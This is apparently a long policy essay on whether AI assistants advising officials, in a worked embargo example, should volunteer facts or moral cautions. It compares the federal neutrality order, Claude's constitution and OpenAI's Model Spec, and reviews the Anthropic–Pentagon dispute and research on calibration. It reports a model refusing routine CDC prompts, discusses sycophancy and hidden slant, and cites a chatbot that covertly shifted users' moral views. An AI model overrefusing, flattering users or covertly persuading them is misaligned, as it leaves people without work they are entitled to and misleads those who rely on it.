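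Because the reviewers reported specific faults, readers could see where their account differed from their director's. Those faults don't settle whether the conclusion was true, since a rushed paper can be right. Gabbard went much further than the review and said that President Obama had ordered a story he "knew to be false". Betts expects the criminal accusations to fail. He also doubts that a court could settle the matter for the public, because neither party is likely to accept evidence from the other.

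### Who should judge bias?

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected to the 2026 retractions partly because political appointees had recommended them. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from his office, quotes him as saying that such judgments "must be made by intelligence professionals". He had reason to worry about this board, whose chair, Devin Nunes, became prominent as a congressman by attacking the agencies' work on Russia. But if a whole profession shares an assumption, its members are the least likely to notice it. For example, Kent's office and Kennedy's Soviet experts all believed the same wrong estimate about Cuba.

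Betts suggests choosing an intelligence director from the opposing party, as Kennedy did with John McCone, or giving directors fixed terms that don't end with a presidency. Either would make a finding of bias more credible, but reviewers would still need to know what to look for.

O'Neill looked for clear judgments, defensible sources, a separation between evidence and inference, and an absence of advocacy. A reviewer using these criteria would catch most loaded sentences and disguised recommendations, but not a slanted choice of subjects. O'Neill says the choice of subjects is not itself evidence of politicization, and he is right about any single paper. But across several hundred papers, an agency could compare the subjects its analysts covered with those officials had requested, and investigate the differences.

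Reviewers should be tested too. If they reject the paper on women who recruit for white supremacists, someone could give other reviewers a version about women who recruit for the Islamic State, with the same structure and equally strong evidence. If the second group accepts it, the fault may lie with the reviewers. Nineteen out of 300 is about 6 percent, but that is not the rate of bias at the CIA unless the board picked the 300 papers at random. And if most of the 19 concerned diversity, as an official told the Times, either the analysts were more biased on that subject or the reviewers examined it more closely.

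A swapped test like this takes weeks with a human team, and the analysts may guess its purpose. An agency can run hundreds of pairs overnight with an AI assistant.

### How values get into a model

A model that has never held a job or voted still has leanings, which come from at least four places.

The first influence on a model's values is the text it learned from. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of writing, so it picks up which facts usually go together and which words writers prefer. If most articles about embargoes dwell on hungry civilians rather than the crimes of the target government, the model's memos will tend to do the same. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that models can "reflect skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data".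 The developer influences what the model picks up by deciding which texts to leave out.

Human ratings come next. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. That model gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual setup the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a memo that warns about hospitals (A) to one that doesn't (B). The difference in the memos' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training pushes the assistant toward higher scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its earlier behavior. If the assistant was equally likely to write either memo before training, the best tradeoff makes A more likely than B by a factor of e^(0.41/β). At β = 1, that ratio is 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1,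 it is about 58 to 1, so the minister gets the warning 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of raters preferred the memo without it.

Developers also write principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has more than 20,000 words on the model's values and character, and a Lawfare podcast describes it as both a transparency document and a training tool. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles and is then trained on the rewritten versions. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, replacing some human ratings. Outsiders can read and challenge a published constitution, which they can't do with the tastes of anonymous raters. But a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify whether an assistant should emphasize the patients in the hospitals or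 the people the hostile government is persecuting.

Finally, the assistant takes instructions from its operator, the organization that deploys it. "Always report effects on civilians" and "report only effects on our own forces" would produce very different memos about the embargo from the same evidence. These instructions are the easiest source of values to inspect, since an agency can read them and change them in minutes. Telling the assistant to "be neutral" is less useful than it sounds, because the assistant must then work out from its training what neutral means.

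An agency that finds a slant can remove its own instructions and run the same questions again. If the slant disappears, its instructions caused it. If the slant remains, only the developer is likely to have the earlier versions of the model needed to tell whether the data, the ratings or the principles caused it.

### One model and many analysts

Suppose twenty analysts estimate the chance of talks, and each one's leanings typically move the answer by 10 percentage points in one direction or the other. If their leanings are unrelated, many of them cancel out. The typical error in the average is

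10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where n is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between their leanings. With twenty analysts and ρ = 0, it is about 2.2 points. If they all use the same assistant and ρ rises to 0.5, it is 7.2 points. Adding more analysts barely helps, because even a thousand would leave an error of 7.1. If they all simply copy the assistant, ρ is 1 and the full 10 points remain.

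Readers can also learn to allow for one analyst's gloom by comparing him with his colleagues. That becomes harder if they all use the same model. If one model did all the jobs that the CIA plans to give AI, a report it wrongly ranked as unimportant might never reach a human, and the model would tend to miss the same things when checking a draft as it did when writing it.

A shared model does have an advantage over a staff of analysts because an agency can test it before anyone relies on it. According to the California court record, cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model on prompts resembling real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. An installed model doesn't change on its own, but the same record shows that an update replaces the whole model, so a new slant could reach every office on the same day.

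### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began over limits on use, which are rules about what a customer may do with a model. Opinions in the output affect what the model writes even when the customer is using it as agreed. A supplier sets a limit on use when it forbids the minister to plan attacks on hospitals with its assistant. The assistant puts an opinion in the output when it lowers its estimate of the chance of talks because it disapproves of embargoes. The minister can read the limit in the contract and buy from someone else, but he may never discover that the estimate was lowered.

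In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. The restrictions on the department's version of Claude existed only in the contract, according to the undisputed facts in the California case. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. The contract explicitly permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, so the two limits had little to do with what an analyst's memo would say.

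Anthropic gave a factual reason for the limits and a moral one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. By Rudner's argument, this was partly a value judgment too, since somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The government replied that elected leaders and their appointees run the military, and a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. That is a strong argument against letting a company supervise operations, but it doesn't show that the company must sell, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

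Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also objected to the output. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained of a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". Semafor quotes him as saying he didn't want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model with such a bias. His memo justifying the ban warned of "hidden biases".

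The concern is legitimate, since training gives models leanings that a buyer can't see in a contract. But Michael's memo offered little evidence that Claude had slanted any work. The nearest example in the case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Unlike a hidden bias, a refusal is obvious to the person who gets it. The "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed a hidden bias, because it governs what the customer may do and doesn't change how the model is trained.

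The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department had not explained why its own testing would fail to find hidden biases, and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. In the majority's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

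According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. Every developer shapes its models that way, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

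On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive branch since 2018. For now, the Washington designation and the California ruling against the other designation both stand.

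The department wasn't waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by the following month. The CIA also wants several suppliers, according to Defense One. Using several lets an agency compare their answers, though models that learned from much the same text may have similar biases. Changing suppliers removes Anthropic's two limits, but the new models are also shaped by someone's choice of data, raters and principles. Federal buying rules now call for ideological neutrality, and the department would still have to test whether the replacements are neutral.

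## What current rules tell AI assistants to do

When a government agency buys an AI assistant, two sets of rules apply. The government limits what kind of model the agency may buy, and the developer trains the model to follow the developer's own principles. Both sets address unsolicited opinions, but the people who wrote them were thinking more about party politics and everyday users than about ministers deciding on matters such as embargoes.

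### The federal order on neutral AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It covers the large language models that federal agencies buy. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it on December 11, 2025.

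The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

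Truth-seeking clearly forbids an assistant from raising its estimate of the chance of talks from 25 to 40 percent to please an eager minister. It less clearly requires the assistant to mention the hospitals, because the minister asked about talks and the assistant can answer that question truthfully without mentioning a blackout. The sentence on hospitals becomes necessary only if the answer would be misleading without it, for example if the minister had asked how the embargo would affect civilians.

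The neutrality principle restricts a normative caution such as "it may be wrong to risk patients' lives" if the caution is a partisan or ideological judgment, and the memo doesn't define either word. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, and concern for hospital patients is very different. But if one party supports the embargo and the other opposes it, a supporter could call the caution partisan.

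The exception applies when a minister asks whether the embargo would be acceptable, because the minister has then prompted the judgment. If the minister hasn't asked, the judgment must be "readily accessible", which could mean that the minister can see it in the memo or that the developer has published the principles behind it. The order lets vendors disclose such judgments through a model's specifications, its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). On the first reading, an open caution is easier to defend than an estimate that the assistant has lowered, without saying so, to reflect a judgment against embargoes. The second reading is looser, since a developer could satisfy it by publishing a long document that ministers never read.

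M-26-04 binds agencies, which pass its requirements on to vendors through contracts. New contracts for language models must include the requirements, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Their contracts should let them drop a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

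The reporting system could lead assistants to say less. A minister can report an unwelcome caution but has nothing to report when a memo leaves out the hospitals. A vendor that fears losing a contract therefore has more reason to train its model to avoid cautions than to volunteer facts. Vendors may not have responded this way, but an agency could reduce the incentive by letting staff report omissions too.

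The memo's requirements don't apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities. Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to those systems "to the extent practicable" and refers them to other policies, including ODNI's ethics principles for AI. So a Treasury official who asks an ordinary office AI assistant about an embargo has more protection under this memo than a CIA analyst who asks the same question on a classified network, though the analyst still has to follow Directive 203.

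### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company published the document on January 21, 2026, and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character. It has no legal force. Askell and colleagues expect to revise it and say that Claude's behavior might not always match it.

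Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A government agency may have a specialized model, so it should ask Anthropic which parts of the constitution apply before relying on any of them.

Claude's Constitution generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It asks Claude to weigh a situation as an experienced professional would, and it acknowledges that this makes Claude's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a drawback for an agency, because two memos on the same embargo, one with a caution and one without, could both be reasonable applications of the constitution.

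The constitution is clearer about facts. It gives Claude a duty to volunteer useful information, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. In one of its examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude should point out any others it notices because the user probably wants the whole program to work. By the same reasoning, a minister who asks about talks probably wants to know about a side effect as large as a hospital blackout. The analogy is weaker if the minister already knows about the blackout and doesn't see it as a mistake, having accepted it or even considered it useful pressure on the hostile government.

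The constitution lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked among the ways a model can be too cautious. Askell and colleagues also worry that if they taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. A rule requiring a moral warning in every embargo memo could have a similar effect on the model, and could also teach the minister to skip the warnings.

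A warning against moralizing still allows a brief objection. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can "voice its concerns" but should then try to fix it the user's way. Similarly, in the embargo case, the assistant would state its concern in one sentence and then provide the analysis the minister requested.

However, the constitution bases this deference on people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Programmers who insist on a clumsy fix mostly create problems for themselves. An embargo is also within a minister's purview, but patients in another country would suffer the consequences. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should consider, and they rank being ethical above being helpful. This implies that the patients' interests count, but it doesn't establish how much they count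 or whether considering them means speaking up for the patients.

Under the constitution, Claude should by default be reticent about its own opinions on contested political questions. Whether to impose an embargo is usually such a question, so Claude shouldn't volunteer that this one would be wrong. It is easier to defend Claude saying that a blackout in hospitals would be a serious harm, because supporters of the embargo could agree. Claude should also protect users' ability to reason and reach their own conclusions. Conditional advice, such as the earlier advice on exempting hospital fuel, fits this duty well.

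### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's counterpart to the constitution. The quotations below come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 18, 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18. The August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on moral opinions, but both updates included smaller edits, so anyone who writes the Spec into a contract should specify the version.

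OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior." Like the constitution, the Spec isn't law, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. But its rules are more specific than the constitution's, and most of them have a rank that determines who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from the developer (the agency, if it builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model) and then those from the user. "Guidelines" rank last, and context alone can override them.

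By default, the model should answer moral questions by presenting relevant context, such as laws and social norms, "without taking a stance." The exception is fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly say that it is wrong. These rules cover questions that users ask. A minister who asked whether the embargo was acceptable would get the law on sanctions and the main arguments on each side, but probably no verdict.

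In the closest example of an unasked moral comment, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the model starts with ethical questions about the business. Tobacco also kills people, so this is strong evidence against opening an embargo memo with a caution. It is weaker evidence against mentioning the hospitals, because the minister may not know that they depend on imported fuel, while everyone who starts a tobacco company knows that smoking is dangerous.

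OpenAI has a separate rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Knowing about the blackout would change how a reader understands the embargo, though not the answer to the minister's question, because the chance of talks is 25 percent either way. Under the same section, models should explain possible side effects of their advice, particularly ones the request didn't clearly imply. This may not apply to an assistant that only forecasts. But an assistant that recommends closing the smuggling route that supplies the hospitals' generators has given advice with a side effect, and should disclose that effect.

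Under another rule, if a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, the model should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" and then accept the user's decision. Suppose the minister has told the assistant that the government wants to win over the target country's population. The assistant could then write, "Power cuts in hospitals would probably make it harder to win public support." This is a factual warning based on the minister's own goal. If the minister has no goal that the blackout would harm, the assistant has much less basis for a warning. OpenAI does tell models to assume that users have a weak preference for "the general flourishing of humanity", which presumably includes the patients, but also that such assumptions must never override a user's instructions.

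The rule on sycophancy fits the embargo case best. Under it, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. An eager minister and a hesitant one should therefore get the same 25 percent figure and the same sentence about hospitals.

Two other defaults could cause trouble for an agency. OpenAI tells models not to express uncertainty in percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. An assistant might therefore tell the minister that talks "might" happen, which could mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. An agency that wants numbers has to say so in its instructions. Under the other default, an assistant asked to shorten a draft shouldn't make changes the analyst didn't request, though it may point out a problem in a live conversation. If the edited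 text goes straight into another program, the assistant should follow the instructions without comment, so it might have nowhere to mention that a sentence about hospitals is missing.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is drafting a third company document, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on it on September 14. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on keeping humans in control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 onward.

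Requiring human control doesn't settle whether an assistant should offer value judgments. The minister is still in control if an assistant writes "this may be wrong" and leaves the decision to them, but loses some control if it hides information about the hospitals to make the embargo more likely, even if it expresses no opinion. An agency that buys a Microsoft model should check what the final code requires in both cases.

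### The embargo under each text

In the table, the minister has asked only about the chance of talks, and neither the minister nor the agency has given the assistant any other instructions.

| Text | Hospitals would probably lose power | "It may be wrong to risk patients' lives" |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Allowed; required only if the answer would mislead without it | Probably allowed if the minister can see that it is a judgment; riskier if embargoes divide the parties |
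| Claude's constitution | Expected, unless something outweighs it | Discouraged as moralizing, though a brief concern is allowed |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably required, because leaving it out could mislead the minister about the embargo | Discouraged; a note about a conflict with the minister's own goals is allowed |

The entries for the fact are more certain than those for the caution. None of these texts discourages stating a relevant fact, and both companies want their models to be forthcoming. They also discourage unsolicited moral commentary. An assistant that mentioned the hospitals in one plain sentence and stopped would comply with all three texts.

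The agency's instructions can change these results. Suppose the agency tells the assistant to leave out effects on civilians. It may have a good reason, such as a separate office that covers them, or it may want to keep the minister from hearing about them. OpenAI allows explicit instructions from a developer to override its default against withholding information, and it acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has changed the model's default objectivity. Anthropic also gives the organizations that deploy Claude a lot of freedom to restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against the people using it. It is debatable whether hiding effects on hospitals from a minister would do that. The agency can avoid the problem by printing "At the agency's instruction, this memo does not cover effects on civilians" in the memo, so that the minister knows what to ask for.

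### A serious harm that nobody raised

The hardest case for all of these texts is a serious moral cost, such as the hospital blackout, that isn't partisan and that the user hasn't mentioned. The parties may disagree about the embargo, but neither advocates cutting power to hospitals, so the rules on political neutrality don't clearly apply. The rules on users' goals and well-being don't quite fit either, because the people at risk aren't users. The blackout is also an unintended effect of a policy that may be lawful, so it is very different from the genocide and slavery that OpenAI tells its models to condemn.

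No rule specifies a number of deaths at which an unrequested caution stops being moralizing. If the assistant expects ten patients to die in one version of the case and ten thousand in another, it should report the figure in either version, and most people would think the second deserves a stronger warning. The constitution would require Claude to weigh the difference for itself, while the Spec would mostly require the assistant to express the concern through the facts or the minister's own goals.

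The companies have a good reason to leave this open. They write defaults for an enormous number of people, most of whom have already thought about the ethics of what they are doing and don't want a lecture from software. A strong duty to give moral warnings would produce many useless warnings for each useful one. The tobacco example makes sense in that setting.

A minister's decision could kill people who have no say in it, so overlooking a moral problem does more damage than it would in most conversations. But a minister has lawyers, diplomats and political opponents, any of whom may point out the effect on hospitals before the assistant does. An assistant has less reason to add a caution if it has been told that the lawyers have already reviewed the embargo than if its memo goes straight to the minister. The general rules can't account for this, because the companies don't know who else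 will read the memo.

Leaving out the caution may not be neutral. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo. That argument concerns topics a user has raised, but it has some force here. If the memo states the chance of talks to the nearest percentage point but covers the hospitals in half a line, the minister may conclude that the analysts consider the patients a minor issue. The assistant can correct this without moralizing by reporting the expected number of deaths as carefully as the chance of talks.

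The agency therefore has to write part of the rule itself. It can instruct the assistant to report expected deaths in every memo, and specify separately whether and when to add cautions. Before buying, it can also check whether the vendor's instructions cover the embargo case or leave it to the model's judgment. Vought lets agencies request the system prompts that guide a model when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation".

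## Effects on the calibration of human judgment

An agency needs to know how cautions affect readers' estimates before it decides when its assistant should add them. A caution such as "It may be wrong to risk patients' lives" contains no information about how likely anything is, so it shouldn't change a minister's probability estimates. Experiments on moral judgment suggest that it would change many people's estimates.

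### The Brier score

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the embargo will leave hospitals without power for more than a week. The assistant reports that figure and adds the caution, and the minister comes away thinking the chance is 45 percent. The usual measure of such an error is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is

(p − o)²

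where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

A single event can make the worse forecaster look better. If the long blackout happens, a minister who said 45 percent scores 0.3025 and one who said 30 percent scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.2025 and 0.09. Over many events that each have a 30 percent chance, the averages are

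Saying 30 percent: 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Saying 45 percent: 0.3 × 0.3025 + 0.7 × 0.2025 = 0.2325

If q is the true chance and p is the stated probability, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and nobody can avoid it. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, here 0.15², or 0.0225. Doubling the shift from 15 points to 30 would quadruple the penalty.

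*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on one forecasting benchmark, the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. That difference of 0.025 is only slightly larger than the penalty just described, so a caution that pushed every one of a reader's well-calibrated estimates 15 points off would do nearly as much damage as replacing a superforecaster with an ordinary member of the public.

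The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. If 30 percent of the events on a list happen, someone who says "30 percent" for all of them is perfectly calibrated but shows no such ability. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate the score's calibration error, which he called reliability, from this ability, which he called resolution.

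### Disliking an option and misjudging its risks

People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use their overall feeling about something to judge its risks and benefits.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea on 213 University of Oregon students, who read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each group's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and made them sound either high or low. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risks from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text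 didn't discuss benefits.

The effect was inconsistent. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a two-study replication, confirmed the main result but found that stressing low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier.

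Those texts contained facts about risks and benefits, whereas a normative caution expresses a moral view. Liu and Ditto (2013) came closer to testing a caution in *What Dilemma?*. They asked people about capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing that it is inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. People who read that the death penalty is immoral still came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill the innocent, and the other essay had the reverse effect.

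In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto attribute this to a wish for consistency. People are uncomfortable believing that an act is wrong but works, so they adjust their beliefs about whether it works. They also describe a study by other researchers in which people read about a terrorist plot that interrogators had foiled using both coerced and freely given information. Those who found harsh interrogation morally acceptable thought the coerced information was more valuable than the freely given information.

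Moral disapproval can also change how dangerous a situation seems. In the experiments behind *No Child Left Alone*, Ashley Thomas and colleagues described children whom a parent had left alone for less than an hour, changing only the parent's reason within each scenario. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that the 1,328 participants thought a child was in more danger if the mother had gone to meet a lover than if she had gone to work, and in less danger if a car had knocked her unconscious. In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure* (2023), O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered study of 841 Americans. In one scenario, Joe gets stuck in an elevator with five strangers for 25 minutes on his way either to help an elderly neighbor or to buy cocaine. His errand doesn't affect his risk of infection.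 Participants generally judged exposure for good reasons to be safer, but the effects were small.

An average can hide such effects. Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, surveyed 1,500 Americans on six contested subjects, including migration and abortion. Some had to answer questions about values before they judged factual claims, and others judged only the claims. Average factual beliefs were almost identical in the two groups. But the value questions moved people on the left and the right toward the beliefs typical of their own side, by nearly as much as the two sides had differed to begin with.

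A caution about the embargo could divide readers in the same way. Suppose it leads opponents of the embargo to put the chance of a long blackout at 40 percent, while supporters, annoyed by the caution, put it at 20 percent. If the two groups are the same size, the average is still the correct 30 percent, but every reader's expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. An agency that compared only the averages would conclude that the caution was harmless.

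### Reading a caution as evidence

A minister could also reasonably raise the estimate. Intelligence services often know more than they can put in a report, so the minister may suspect that the assistant added a warning because of information it left out.

Suppose an assistant tells a minister that there is a 30 percent chance of a long blackout, and adds a caution. If the minister believes that the assistant is twice as likely to add a caution when a long blackout is coming as when it isn't, Bayes' rule doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or a probability of about 46 percent. This update is correct if the caution depends on evidence that the estimate left out. If the assistant already used all its evidence to reach 30 percent, the minister has counted some of it twice.

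The two mechanisms need different remedies. Explaining that the 30 percent already accounts for all the evidence addresses the minister's suspicion, but not a feeling of disapproval.

### What nobody has tested

A brief search found no experiment that gave readers the same evidence and the same AI estimate, with and without a moral caution. The closest match is Liu and Ditto's essay experiment, which had no AI adviser and didn't measure calibration.

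There is some evidence that AI can change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgments shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for, whether stricter or more lenient, and had shifted further two weeks later. The participants didn't realize the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

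Researchers have therefore measured the two steps separately. A chatbot can change moral judgments, and moral arguments can change factual beliefs, but it is an inference that one sentence in a memo would do both to an official. A conversation designed to persuade is much stronger than "it may be wrong", and a minister who has argued about embargoes for years probably has firmer beliefs than a volunteer in a survey. The 15-point shift in the example is only illustrative, and the real shift could be close to zero.

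A caution could even improve calibration. If an eager minister had started at 15 percent, a push to 30 would correct the estimate. But to correct the estimate this way, the assistant would need to know how far it was from the truth, and in which direction. Giving the minister the number would be more reliable.

### Costs that nobody estimates

An assistant can also harm calibration by leaving out a risk. Suppose it doesn't mention the 60 percent chance, from the earlier example, that the hospitals lose power at some point. A minister who never thinks of hospitals won't state a probability, so there is no estimate to score, but may plan as if the risk were small. If the plan makes sense only for a risk of about 10 percent, the equivalent penalty is (0.10 − 0.60)², or 0.25. That is about eleven times the penalty for the exaggerated estimate of a long blackout.

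This too is an inference, and the 10 percent is an assumption, since someone else may tell the minister about the hospitals. Still, the comparison suggests that leaving out a likely downside can do more damage than exaggerating a less likely one. This supports stating the fact and its probability, which the assistant can do without adding a caution.

Telling readers that a text omits something may not keep the omission from skewing their judgment. Finucane and colleagues told the students who read about benefits that the technologies also had risks, which the texts would not cover. The students' average risk ratings still fell for all three technologies. If an agency leaves effects on civilians out of its memos and says so, ministers may still underestimate those effects after reading about the embargo's advantages.

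### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Researchers know more about what happens when an assistant only helps people forecast. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment, run in November 2023, in which 991 people were given six questions about quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group got the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

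Both groups that used GPT-4 made smaller errors than the control group. The good assistant reduced errors by 24 percent and the biased one by 28 percent. These surprisingly similar results depended heavily on a question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent.

When asked directly about the refugees and migrants, the biased assistant gave a figure almost six times too high, yet its users did about as well on that question as the control group, so they didn't simply copy it. They may have recognized that the number was absurd. An estimate that puts the chance of talks 15 points too high doesn't look absurd, so this result gives little reason to expect that a minister would catch the error. The experiment also can't show whether the assistants improved calibration, because Schoenegger and colleagues scored the six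 answers by their distance from the true quantity, not as probabilities.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did use probabilities. In her pilot study, 77 people forecast events that were listed on the betting site Polymarket and would resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts, and some teams could use an AI model. Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the model.

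| Forecasters | Number | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone | 4 | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's own odds | | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI, although their results ranged from excellent to terrible. Those who used the AI to check an existing guess would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their own reasoning when they should have used it to challenge that reasoning. A minister who asks for an assessment after promising the embargo is in much the same position, and a sycophantic assistant would make the problem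 worse.

However, two of these groups had only nine people each, and nobody assigned participants to a style. The people who worked through questions with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. Ming calls the findings preliminary and plans a larger study.

### How far to trust the assistant's number

A reader who always accepts an assistant's estimate is overrelying on it only if the reader could have done better. That condition is now hard to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on a public benchmark by July 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found that its ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question in a tournament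 in early 2026, a margin that could easily have been luck. The gap was 20 points a year earlier.

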